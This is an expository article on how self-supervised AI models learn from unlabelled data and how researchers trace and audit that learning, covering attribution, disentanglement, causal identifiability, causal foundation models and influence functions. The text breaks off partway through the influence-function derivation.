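# Tracing and checking what AI systems learn from unlabelled observational data

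## How AI systems learn from data that nobody has labelled

Self-supervised learning trains AI systems on targets taken from the data itself, such as the next word of a sentence or a hidden part of a photograph. Large language models and many image models acquire most of their knowledge this way. They learn from unlabelled observational data, meaning records that people collected without marking correct answers or changing anything to see its effect. Examples include web pages, holiday photographs and telescope surveys.

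Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, rather than a list of facts. Tracing what the system has learned means finding out where a given answer came from, and checking it means establishing whether that answer is right and whether similar answers would be right on new inputs. Both tasks are harder than with older kinds of software because of how these systems are trained.

### Three training objectives

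A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" 50 per cent, "London" 20 and "Berlin" 10. The training document continues with "Paris". The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, here −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower that error, and makes the change. The model might then give "Paris" 60 per cent, for an error of 0.51. If the document had continued with "London", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "London".

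The program repeats this step on an enormous scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open language model. Its larger version has 32 billion weights and took in about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main training phase, or roughly 170 per weight. The weights hold the net effect of all the small changes, since they have no room for a copy of all that text.

Image models can learn by filling in missing parts of images. In a masked autoencoder, the program cuts a photograph into square patches and hides many of them, often 75 per cent. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers called a representation. A second network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels from that representation. If *f* is the encoder, *g* the decoder, *x* the full image and *x′* the image with patches hidden, training reduces the squared difference ‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x′*))‖²,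 summed over many images. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, trained a model of this kind, Pixio, on two billion web images. In one example, it fills in a person's hidden reflection from the visible person. They also found that small holes make the task too easy, because the model can copy from neighbouring patches, so they hid blocks of four by four patches. The encoder's weights retain a way of summarising an image that helps to predict its missing parts.

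Matching views works without any reconstruction. The program takes two crops of one photograph of a dog, perhaps the head in one and the whole animal in the other, and passes both through the network. The error is the distance between the two representations. On its own, this objective has a useless solution, because giving every image the same representation makes the distance always zero. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar distinguish two families of remedy in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025). Contrastive methods also push apart the representations of different images, while non-contrastive methods use only matching pairs and rule out the useless solution with other constraints. Actual systems combine these ideas. Meta's DINOv3, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), compares two large and eight small crops of each image,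 adds a term that spreads representations out, and includes a task of filling in hidden patches. The trained weights encode which images belong close together and which differences between them to ignore.

### What a database has and a set of weights lacks

A database might hold the row "France, capital, Paris". The row is stored in a known place, so anyone with access can look it up, correct it or delete it. A careful operator also records who entered it, from what source and when. Expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, stored their knowledge in a similar form, using if-then rules that a specialist could read one by one.

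Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describe facts and linguistic patterns as tangled together across billions of weights, which makes a single fact hard to inspect, verify or update. *Co-LMLM* (2026) and *KARLA* (2026) describe the same problem, and all three projects try to move facts out of the weights into an external store. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to extract 54.6 million facts of the form (entity, relation) → value from about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text. They then trained new models to look these values up, and excluded the looked-up values from the training error so that training did not reward memorising them.

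In a test of forgetting, deleting facts from the store removed them from the model without further training, and the model kept the rest of its knowledge. The models also stayed competitive. When they generated biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9 per cent of the statements from a model with 382 million weights, compared with 34.0 per cent for a standard model with seven billion.

This remedy is partial because the store of Zhao and colleagues holds only short facts about named entities, and everything else the model has learned stays in its weights. Each entry in the store has an address, but it may still be false because software extracted it. *KARLA* adds that giving a model documents to consult does not stop it from using facts in its weights.

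An auditor of an ordinary network has no specification to check it against. The network is trained to minimise prediction error, without any statement of which facts or rules it should acquire, and quite different internal accounts may fit the same records equally well. The network does not store each fact separately, so the auditor cannot read through its contents or sample them. The training data do not provide an answer key, because the target is whatever text came next in the document, which may be false, outdated or a joke. Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey of ways to trace model outputs, also judge comprehensive testing practically unattainable for models with so many interacting weights.

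### Knowledge as what a model can use

Nobody can read what a model has learned directly from its weights, so researchers say a model knows something to the extent that it can use that information to answer questions or make predictions. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) tested this by turning facts into fill-in-the-blank statements and recording how highly a model ranked the right word against every other word in a fixed vocabulary. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes a similar method that compares the model's surprisal (the same negative logarithm used as the training error) for candidate answers such as "Paris", "London" and "Berlin". Both methods need an answer key from outside the training process.

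Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a more exact definition. For one question, collect the correct answers and the plausible wrong ones, form every pair of a correct and a wrong answer, and let some method score each answer using the model. The degree of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Two correct phrasings, "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and two wrong answers, "London" and "New York", make four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. A model that ranks the correct answer higher in three of them has K = 0.75. A model fully knows the fact only if K = 1 for every way of wording the question.

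The figure depends heavily on the scoring method. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They scored the answers once from the models' output probabilities and once with a probe, a small classifier trained on the models' internal representations. The probe found more knowledge in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent and ranged from 14 to 57 per cent across the models. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights. It is less clear whether a fact that only a probe can extract should count as the model's knowledge, since the model did not use it in its answers.

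The corresponding test for an image model is whether its representations can be used to predict facts about the scene. Yang and colleagues froze Pixio's encoder and fitted a linear regression to its output to predict how far away each part of an indoor scene was. The typical error was 0.366, compared with 0.595 for the original masked autoencoder, and neither encoder had been trained on distance labels.

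### Three causes of an output

An AI system's answer depends on its training data, the features of the input and the model's internal computation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities developed to study each of these causes, and that they now use much the same techniques. Researchers remove or alter something and see how the output changes, calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes, or fit a simple linear model to the complicated one.

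To study how the input affects the answer "Paris" in the earlier example, researchers can replace "France" with "Italy" and check whether the answer changes. Tests like this can expose a shortcut, a feature that gives right answers for a reason unrelated to the task. To study the internal computation, they can switch off a component of the network and check whether "Paris" is still the top answer. To study the training data, they can remove a document, train the model again and ask the same question. Changing a word takes only one more run of the model, but removing a document takes a new training run, so researchers estimate the document's effect with influence functions instead.

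These explanations are compatible. The data shaped the weights, and the model then used the weights to process the input, so a complete account of one answer would include all three. Many current systems also fetch documents while answering. Pang and colleagues treat this external material as a separate source, but the model receives it as part of the input.

### Documents that shaped an answer and documents that support it

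The question "Where did the model get this?" has two meanings, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues separate in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023). A document corroborates an answer if the answer matches it, paraphrases it or follows from it. The document need not have been in the training data, and it would support the same answer from a different model equally well. A document contributes to an answer if a model trained without it would have behaved differently, so whether it contributes depends on the particular model.

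For example, a model answers the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers". If the model would have said "At least 3,000 kilometers" had it been trained without a certain page, that page contributed to the answer, because the vaguer reply does not support the original one. If it would have said "3,475,000 meters", the page did not contribute in this sense, because the claim is the same. Most methods in use are cruder. They measure how much the model's error on the original answer changes, and that error can change even when the meaning stays the same.

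A text can support a model's answer without having shaped it, or shape the answer without supporting it. A page published after training ended may support the answer perfectly but cannot have shaped it. Worledge and colleagues note that attribution methods sometimes flag training texts whose content has nothing to do with the answer. If ten thousand pages give the moon's diameter, deleting any one of them would probably change nothing, so each would look unimportant even though the model learned the number from them collectively. More generally, Zhang and colleagues point out that removing examples one at a time overlooks how they interact.

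A source that supports a model's claim lets a reader check the claim, but it explains little about why the model made it and gives the developer little help in repairing the model if the claim is wrong. A document that contributed to the model making the claim helps with the repair, but the document may itself be mistaken, so finding it does not establish whether the claim is true.

### Human choices in data without labels

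Lao (2026), in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, argues that human judgement shapes what a model learns even when nobody labels the data. It enters through the selection and filtering of data, and through the training objective and its augmentations. Augmentations are artificial changes, such as cropping and flipping, that produce a second view of an image. Some of this human influence is present before any researcher handles the data. Lao's image searches for "cup" returned many cups with the handle on the right, and searches for "tiger" mostly returned centred animals in standard poses.

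Deliberately selecting unlabelled images can affect how well a model performs. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion Instagram images and used an automatic procedure to select a balanced set of 1.689 billion. They then added images similar to those in chosen reference collections, along with some entire public datasets. In a shortened trial, they trained one model on the raw pool and another on the curated mixture. Both models had the same training objective, so the differences in accuracy came from the choice of images. The model trained on the mixture was 87.0 per cent accurate at recognising species in the iNaturalist collection, compared with 70.1 per cent for the model trained on the raw pool. The difference was much smaller on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, where the models scored 87.2 and 84.8 per cent respectively.

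Text goes through similar sorting. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They kept only English documents and filtered them by length, repetition and spam, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality. The team had trained it on examples of good text that they picked, including plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations. They also trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and chose the mixture that seemed likely to do best on a set of tests. That mixture gave far more weight to science and software than the web does. The team's choice of tests therefore helped determine the training data.

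Such filters can also favour qualities that their designers did not intend. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. All three "educational quality" filters tested gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. Depending on the filter, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the documents fell short of the usual threshold in their original form but passed it once rewritten. These percentages are approximate because the model may have altered some content along with the style, but the shift appeared in all 26 subject areas examined with one of the filters.

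Augmentation adds a different kind of knowledge. Lao points out that flipping a photograph from left to right is harmless for recognising dogs but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. In a toy experiment by Esser and colleagues, the data points lay on two intersecting discs, one for each class, and only 15 points had labels. One method made a second view of a point by rotating it within its own disc. Training on these pairs improved later classification markedly as the number of unlabelled points grew. But whoever writes that rotation must already know which disc each point belongs to, and so supplies the class without writing a label.

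Yang and colleagues accept that human assumptions persist in self-supervised training, and they see pixel prediction with light curation as the way to reduce them. They still thinned out product photographs and text-heavy images because they thought these should not dominate the training data. Their model, Pixio, did slightly worse than DINOv2 and DINOv3 in one test of depth estimation on driving scenes, which they attribute to the street images in DINOv2's training data.

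Lao argues that developers should state the human choices in a learning system precisely because every such system involves them. This is a reply to the objection that pointing out unavoidable choices settles nothing. Lao also accepts that some useful assumptions come from geometry or motion and owe little to human taste. The reply is persuasive for an auditor, because a developer can write these choices down even though nobody can read the weights. Lao's proposed checklist for vision research covers the data sources and filtering rules, any earlier model the system builds on, the augmentations and their known failures, and whether anyone tuned the system on the data later used to test it.

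## What observation alone leaves undetermined

Different accounts of how the world works can predict the same observations. More data cannot decide between such accounts, so a model may fit its training data perfectly and still have learned the wrong one. It might predict planetary orbits well, for instance, without having learned the force law behind them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, possibly up to a stated ambiguity such as the choice of units. When several patterns fit the data equally well, which one a model learns depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some patterns over others. This bias comes from choices such as the network's design, the training objective and the augmentations that Lao wants developers to write down.

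The problem affects two things an auditor would like to establish: whether the numbers in a model's representation correspond to real properties of the world, and whether the model has learned causal relationships.

### Hidden factors and the rotation problem

Many theories of representation learning assume that a few hidden factors generate each observation. For a picture of a disc, the factors might be the disc's size and brightness. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in the representation. An auditor could then read size from one number and brightness from another, and check whether the model relies on brightness where it should not.

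Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled observations alone. For two or more statistically independent factors, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d), there are infinitely many functions *f* such that *f*(*z*) has the same probability distribution as *z*, although every component of *f*(*z*) depends on every component of *z*. Replacing *z* with *f*(*z*), and adjusting the rest of the model to match, gives a second model that fits the data equally well, but a representation that is disentangled under the first model is entangled under the second.

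The idea is easiest to see with two factors that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, also called Gaussian. Suppose that size *z*₁ and brightness *z*₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of many discs is therefore a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

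*w*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *w*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2.

These are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the original decoder *g* draws a disc from *z*₁ and *z*₂, a new decoder can start from *w*₁ and *w*₂, undo the rotation,

*z*₁ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)/√2 and *z*₂ = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/√2,

and then apply *g*. Both models generate the same pictures with the same probabilities. But raising *w*₁ by one unit makes the disc larger and brighter at once, by 0.71 units each, so *w*₁ is neither size nor brightness. No number of pictures can show which pair of factors is the real one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem holds even with infinite data.

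This simple version depends on the Gaussian shape. If each factor is equally likely to take any value in a range, the scatter plot is a filled square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The diamond's coordinates are not independent, because a value of *w*₁ near its maximum forces *w*₂ close to zero. An algorithm can find the original axes by searching for the rotation that makes the coordinates independent.

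Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent factors from linear mixtures (weighted sums), as long as no more than one factor is Gaussian. It cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the factors. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) illustrates the method with photographs. The pixel intensities of a natural photograph are clearly non-Gaussian, while those of several photographs blended together are closer to Gaussian, so an algorithm can unmix the photographs by making the pixel intensities of its output images less Gaussian.

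When the mixture is nonlinear, the observations again leave the factors undetermined. A nonlinear *f* can stretch each evenly spread factor into a Gaussian one, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and squash the results back into the original range. With factors between 0 and 1, this moves the point (0.5, 0.9) to about (0.82, 0.82), yet the points still fill the square evenly. The relation between a scene and the pixels of its photograph is nonlinear, so ICA applied directly to images has no general guarantee of recovering the factors.

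Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods avoided the problem in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image collections whose true factors were known. The random starting point and the tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. Disentanglement may still be possible on real data, because the theorem covers arbitrary data and real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. They advised researchers to state that bias explicitly.

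### When a model can recover the factors

Several results from 2026 specify what structure would be enough. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) first distinguishes two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the same kind of model gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the real factors. The difference matters in an audit because two separately trained models could agree closely while both encode *w*₁ and *w*₂ instead of size and brightness.

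Their main theorem concerns consistency between training runs. It assumes that the data settle the network's final outputs, and that the layers after the representation roughly preserve distances. If those layers locally stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, the representations from any two runs match to within

ε = *c*√(2*L* + *L*²)Δ

after a rigid transformation, which means a rotation, reflection or shift. The numbers *c* and Δ do not depend on *L*. When *L* = 0 the match is exact, but the tolerance grows quickly. The square root is already 0.14 when *L* = 0.01, and 0.46 when *L* = 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that *L* is difficult to measure in practice, although several common training techniques tend to keep it small.

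This theorem leaves the same rotation ambiguity as the disc example. If the representation is suitably non-Gaussian, ICA can largely remove it, leaving only the order and signs of the numbers undetermined. Nelson and colleagues tested ICA on two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. When they only reordered the numbers, the average mismatch was 21.9 per cent of the width of the representation space. The best rigid transformation, calculated by comparing the two copies directly, reduced it to 15.0 per cent. ICA, which does not compare the copies, reduced it to 20.2 per cent, a quarter of the improvement from the best rigid transformation. For masked autoencoders, ICA achieved nearly 60 per cent of that improvement.

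Matching the real factors requires stronger assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must itself roughly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly. Nelson and colleagues tested the approach on images with known factors and measured the extent to which each number in the representation tracks a single factor. On Shapes3D, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's score from 0.34 to 0.79, above the best specialised method's 0.61. On photographs of a real robot arm it scored 0.44, below the best specialised method's 0.51. Following earlier work, they also used the known factors to choose among trained models, but those factors aren't known for ordinary data.

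An experiment with microscope images of cells gives some evidence from a case where the factors are unknown. The images vary with the laboratory equipment as well as the biology. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the representations of a large masked autoencoder, then trained a classifier to recognise cells in which a particular gene had been disturbed. They tested it on laboratory plates not used in its training. For the gene MTOR, ICA raised the score from 0.690 to 0.705, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a random rotation lowered it to 0.679. ICA improved the score for all six genes they report, so the axes it found were more useful than arbitrary ones, but the gains were small.

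Sequential data offer another way to narrow the possibilities. Mikulasch and Zenke study models that predict the next representation from earlier ones, as some video models do. They assume that the real hidden variables follow a predictable path plus Gaussian noise of constant shape. They also assume that the encoder never gives two different observations the same representation, and that the predictions cover the whole space of hidden variables. Perfect training then recovers the real variables up to an affine map. In one dimension, an affine map multiplies by one constant and adds another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. In several dimensions, it can also rotate, stretch and slant the space.

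The theorem depends on the noise being Gaussian. A nonlinear map of the hidden variables would distort the bell shape of the prediction errors, whereas an affine map leaves them Gaussian. The theorem therefore excludes nonlinear scrambling but still permits the mixture of size and brightness. Mikulasch and Zenke tested it on synthetic images of a moving dot, distorted by a swirl. A linear formula predicted the dot's true position from the learned representation with an *R*² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Models trained with an approximation that takes less compute, of the kind the video model V-JEPA uses, recovered the system only approximately.

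Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, look instead at how each factor affects the observation. If *f* turns factors into an image, they require

(∂*f*/∂*z*ᵢ) · (∂*f*/∂*z*ⱼ) = 0

for every pair of different factors. Small changes in different factors must alter the image in perpendicular directions, which happens, for example, when they affect separate pixels. A further technical condition rules out structure that appears only when several factors vary together. Under these conditions the factors are identifiable if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. They are also identifiable if they are correlated, as long as every combination of values can occur. Altitude and temperature, for example, usually go together, but a heated room on a mountain breaks the pattern. The order of the factors stays open, and so does the scale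 of each one, which may be stretched unevenly.

Among 720 trained models, those with and without the perpendicularity requirement fitted the data equally well, but only those with it came close to the true factors. This result is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because perpendicularity is an inductive bias of the kind they said was necessary. Simon and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a challenge to the claim that disentanglement without labels is impossible. The requirement also suits some factors better than others. Enlarging a disc mostly changes pixels at its edge, while brightening it mostly changes pixels inside, so size and brightness nearly meet the requirement. Two lamps shining on the same wall are separate causes of the picture, but they fail the requirement because they brighten the same pixels.

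A model can have a bias of this kind without anyone having chosen it. The variational autoencoder, a popular model, often disentangles simple images, and researchers had usually attributed this to its assumption that the factors are independent. Simon and colleagues kept that assumption but replaced a separate, standard simplification that had been favouring perpendicular effects. One disentanglement score then fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on a collection of simple 3D scenes.

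In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) object that practitioners can rarely verify assumptions like these, and that most of the guarantees fail under even mild violations. They conclude that groups of factors can be recovered under weaker assumptions, chiefly that the generating process is smooth and loses no information. If sunshine and wind affect one instrument, and wind and rain affect another, a model could separate wind, which affects both, from the factors that affect only one. Factors that affect the same instruments may stay mixed together. An auditor would then know that a block of numbers concerns only one instrument, but not what each number means. Researchers who study the inside of a network face a similar ambiguity, since different circuits can account for the same behaviour.

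### Seeing, doing and imagining

A representation that matches the real factors may still not show which factors cause which others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged questions about causes on a ladder with three rungs, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining.

| Rung | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(*y* \| *x*) | How common is good health among people who take a certain vitamin? |
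| Doing | P(*y* \| do(*x*)) | How common would it be if everyone took the vitamin? |
| Imagining | P(*y*ₓ \| *x*′, *y*′) | Would this healthy person, who took the vitamin, have been healthy without it? |

The notation do(*x*) means that someone sets *X* to the value *x*, regardless of what would normally determine *X*. Questions about imagining, also called counterfactual questions, concern a particular case whose outcome is already known.

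With observational data alone, we can directly answer only questions about seeing. Bareinboim and colleagues showed in 2022 that this limit is general, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as saying that information from the lower rungs does not in general settle questions on the higher ones. There are exceptions, such as when a coin toss decides who takes the vitamin, in which case seeing and doing give the same answer.

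### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a survey records whether people take the vitamin (*X* = 1) and whether they are healthy (*Y* = 1). Half take it, and 80 per cent of those who do are healthy, compared with 20 per cent of those who do not.

In one possible world, the vitamin world, chance determines who takes the vitamin, and taking it raises the probability of good health from 20 to 80 per cent. In another, the exercise world, the vitamin has no effect. Half of the people exercise; all of them take the vitamin, and no one else does. Exercise, which the survey does not record, raises the probability of good health from 20 to 80 per cent.

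| | Vitamin world | Exercise world |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the vitamin and is healthy | 40% | 40% |
| Takes the vitamin and is unhealthy | 10% | 10% |
| Does not take it and is healthy | 10% | 10% |
| Does not take it and is unhealthy | 40% | 40% |
| Healthy if everyone takes it | 80% | 50% |
| Healthy if nobody takes it | 20% | 50% |

The survey results are identical, but giving everyone the vitamin would have very different effects. In the exercise world, it would not change who exercises, so the healthy share would be 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 per cent. A model trained on a billion such records would estimate the survey's 80 and 20 per cent very precisely, but it still could not determine the vitamin's effect from those records.

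Causation could also run the other way, with good health making people more inclined to take vitamins. In that case, giving everyone the vitamin would again leave 50 per cent healthy. Beretta (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, notes that for any joint distribution of two variables, one can build a model in which *X* causes *Y* and another in which *Y* causes *X*. Analysts sometimes choose the simpler model, but this adds an assumption that does not come from the data.

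Observational data can even make the worse of two options look better. In an example from Park and Lee, doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Only younger patients can recover, and treatment 1 is slightly worse for them. With one choice of numbers, 37.5 per cent of those on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does. If the doctors gave everyone the same treatment, 30 per cent would recover on treatment 1 and 40 per cent on treatment 0. A system that chose between the treatments by their observed recovery rates would therefore recommend treatment 1, the worse one.

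Experiments settle questions about doing, but they can leave open questions about imagining, such as whether a healthy person who took the vitamin would have been healthy without it. Suppose a trial confirms the vitamin world, with 80 per cent healthy on the vitamin and 20 per cent without it. If the vitamin never harms anyone, the 20 per cent who would be healthy without it are all among the 80 per cent who are healthy with it. The probability that this person would have been healthy anyway is then 20/80, or 25 per cent. But if the vitamin makes exactly those 20 per cent ill and helps everyone else, the probability is zero. Both cases give the same trial results, because nobody can observe one person both with and without the vitamin. Beretta points out that answering such questions requires an assumption about the mechanism itself.

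Analysts do estimate the effects of doing from observational data, by adding assumptions. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, set out the usual ones. The analyst must have recorded enough about people's backgrounds that, among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. This is called ignorability. People of every background must also have some chance of receiving each treatment, which is called positivity. Finally, one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and the treatment must not come in different versions with different effects. If *B* stands for background, the analyst can then compare people with the same background and average the results:

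P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σ_b P(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *B* = *b*) P(*B* = *b*).

Adding a question about exercise to the survey would not fix the calculation in the exercise world. Everyone who exercises takes the vitamin, so positivity fails because there are no exercisers without it for comparison. An analyst would at least notice this gap in the data. Ignorability is more troublesome because, as Stith and colleagues say, nobody can test it in practice. Some other unrecorded factor might always be affecting the results.

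### Reports of experiments and learning how to experiment

A language model's training text is observational, but unlike the survey, it includes reports of experiments that other people carried out. If a medical journal reported that researchers gave the vitamin to people chosen at random and only half were healthy afterwards, a model could learn that result and correctly answer the question about doing.

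Sceptics reply that this is only recitation. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes Willig and colleagues, who argue that language models repeat causal knowledge from their training data and should not be expected to generalise from it. Recitation helps an auditor because a recited claim should have a supporting source that the auditor can check, but it doesn't help with questions that nobody has investigated.

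Lampinen and colleagues asked whether training on such records could give a system something more general, comparing this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook of past experiments and then performing new ones successfully. Their main test used a simulated system of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert program changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learner only imitated recordings of the expert. None of the recordings came from a system in which D influenced E, even indirectly.

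The researchers then let the learner act for itself in systems where D was a main influence on E. It experimented, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than those of four simpler rules, including two based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, it also learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, even in combinations it had not encountered before. The researchers report similar results for a language model with 70 billion weights that was trained only to predict the next word, when they gave it a few examples of experiments with explanations.

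These results do not conflict with the causal hierarchy. The learner acquired a method of finding causes, then discovered the causes by acting. Follow-up tests confirmed that it had to intervene to discover them and could not simply watch. Its training data were also unusually informative because they recorded a near-perfect experimenter working in many different systems. Lampinen and colleagues mention an earlier study of a related task in which imitation performed poorly. The experiment therefore supports claims about what a system can find out when it has tools and permission to act, but it gives no reason to trust the same system's causal claims about a table of survey results.

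### Causal foundation models

Another approach builds the missing assumptions into the training. A causal foundation model is a neural network that estimates causal effects from a new observational dataset without further training. Developers write a program that generates artificial causal systems, each with its own variables, equations and random noise. The program produces observational data from each system and uses the system's equations to calculate what would happen under an intervention. The network learns to predict the calculated result from the observational data. Stith and colleagues describe this as learning from a prior, a probability distribution over the systems that might have generated the data.

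In the two-worlds example, the best estimate depends on the prior. Suppose the prior gives the vitamin world a probability of 70 per cent and the exercise world 30 per cent. The survey data are equally likely in both worlds, so they leave these probabilities unchanged. The best estimate of the share of people who would be healthy if everyone took the vitamin is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 per cent. With the probabilities swapped, it would be 59 per cent, and a larger survey would not bring the two estimates closer together.

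In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) trained a network called TabPFN-CFM to answer questions on all three rungs. They tested it on artificial systems with kinds of equations that were not in its training data. Its average squared error on questions about doing was 0.765, compared with 0.885 for the best rival method. The error fell to 0.739 when they also gave it the true causal links between variables. The same information made almost no difference on questions about seeing (0.537 without it, 0.538 with it). This is what the hierarchy predicts, since knowing the direction of causation adds nothing to a prediction that the observations already support.

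The results on real data are harder to interpret because nobody had carried out the interventions. On a dataset of Amazon sales, TabPFN-CFM had an error of 0.455 on questions about the effects of interventions, compared with 0.593 for the next best method. On law school admissions, its error was about the same as the best rival's (0.904 against 0.900). The correct answers came from software that simulated the interventions using an accepted causal diagram for each dataset, so the test measures agreement with another set of assumptions. In an audit of such a model, the program that generated its artificial training systems deserves as much attention as its test scores.

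### What driving models show about counterfactuals

Developers of self-driving cars use video models, which they call driving world models, that take in recent camera footage and a planned path and generate what the camera would record along that path. Some developers have claimed that these models can reason about counterfactuals. For example, a recording might show a car emerging from a side street, and an investigator could ask what the camera would have recorded if the vehicle carrying it had accelerated a moment earlier. The same car should still emerge, but in a different part of the picture.

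Zhang, Cui and colleagues argue that the usual way of using these models cannot answer this question. The model receives the new path and the footage from before the change, but not the later footage, which shows the other car, so it can only generate something that might plausibly happen. Even then, the result may not show what braking would change. Drivers in recorded traffic may brake because of a danger that the earlier footage does not show, so a model trained on such recordings may treat braking as evidence about the road ahead.

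Real driving never shows what would have happened if the driver had acted differently, so Zhang, Cui and colleagues used a simulator. They ran each scene three times: once as it originally happened, once with the driver acting differently, and once with that different action but without the event, such as the emerging car. This gave 186 test cases. They scored each generated video by its similarity to the second and third runs, with 1 for a match to the second and 0 for a match to the third.

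Used in the ordinary way, the models Vista and DrivingWorld scored 0.38 and 0.31, so their videos were closer to a world in which the event never happened. The videos looked fluent, so their visual quality did not reveal the error. The researchers then estimated the three-dimensional layout of the scene from the later footage, moved that evidence into the new camera view, and let the same models fill in the rest. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

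The test covers only the second after the driver's action changes, and the other vehicles follow fixed scripts, so it doesn't address the harder question of how other drivers would react. The models also contribute little to the improvement. Pasting the transferred evidence over their original videos already gave scores of 0.68 and 0.67.

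## How the influence of a training example is calculated

Asking whether a document shaped a model's answer is a counterfactual question, much like asking what a car's camera would have recorded if the driver had braked. But here a developer can run the experiment, by removing the document, training the model again and comparing the two models. The leave-one-out effect is the result of that comparison. For a training example *z* and a query *q*, such as a question together with the answer the model gave, it is

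(loss on *q* after training without *z*) − (loss on *q* after training with *z*),

where the loss is the error that training reduces. A positive effect means that *z* helped the model with the query, and a negative effect means that it got in the way.

Directly measuring the effect of each of the 9.7 billion web documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated collection would take 9.7 billion training runs, so researchers estimate it from the finished model or from a record of its training.

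### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. They estimate how a model would change if one example were left out of training, by calculating the effect of giving that example very slightly less weight and then extrapolating to giving it none.

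The calculation uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient, written ∇, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, written *H*, is a table with a row and a column for every weight. It shows how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes, and so how sharply the loss curves. The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point.

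1. Training chooses the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over *n* examples, *R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ). At the bottom of the bowl the gradient is zero, so ∇*R*(θ̂) = 0.
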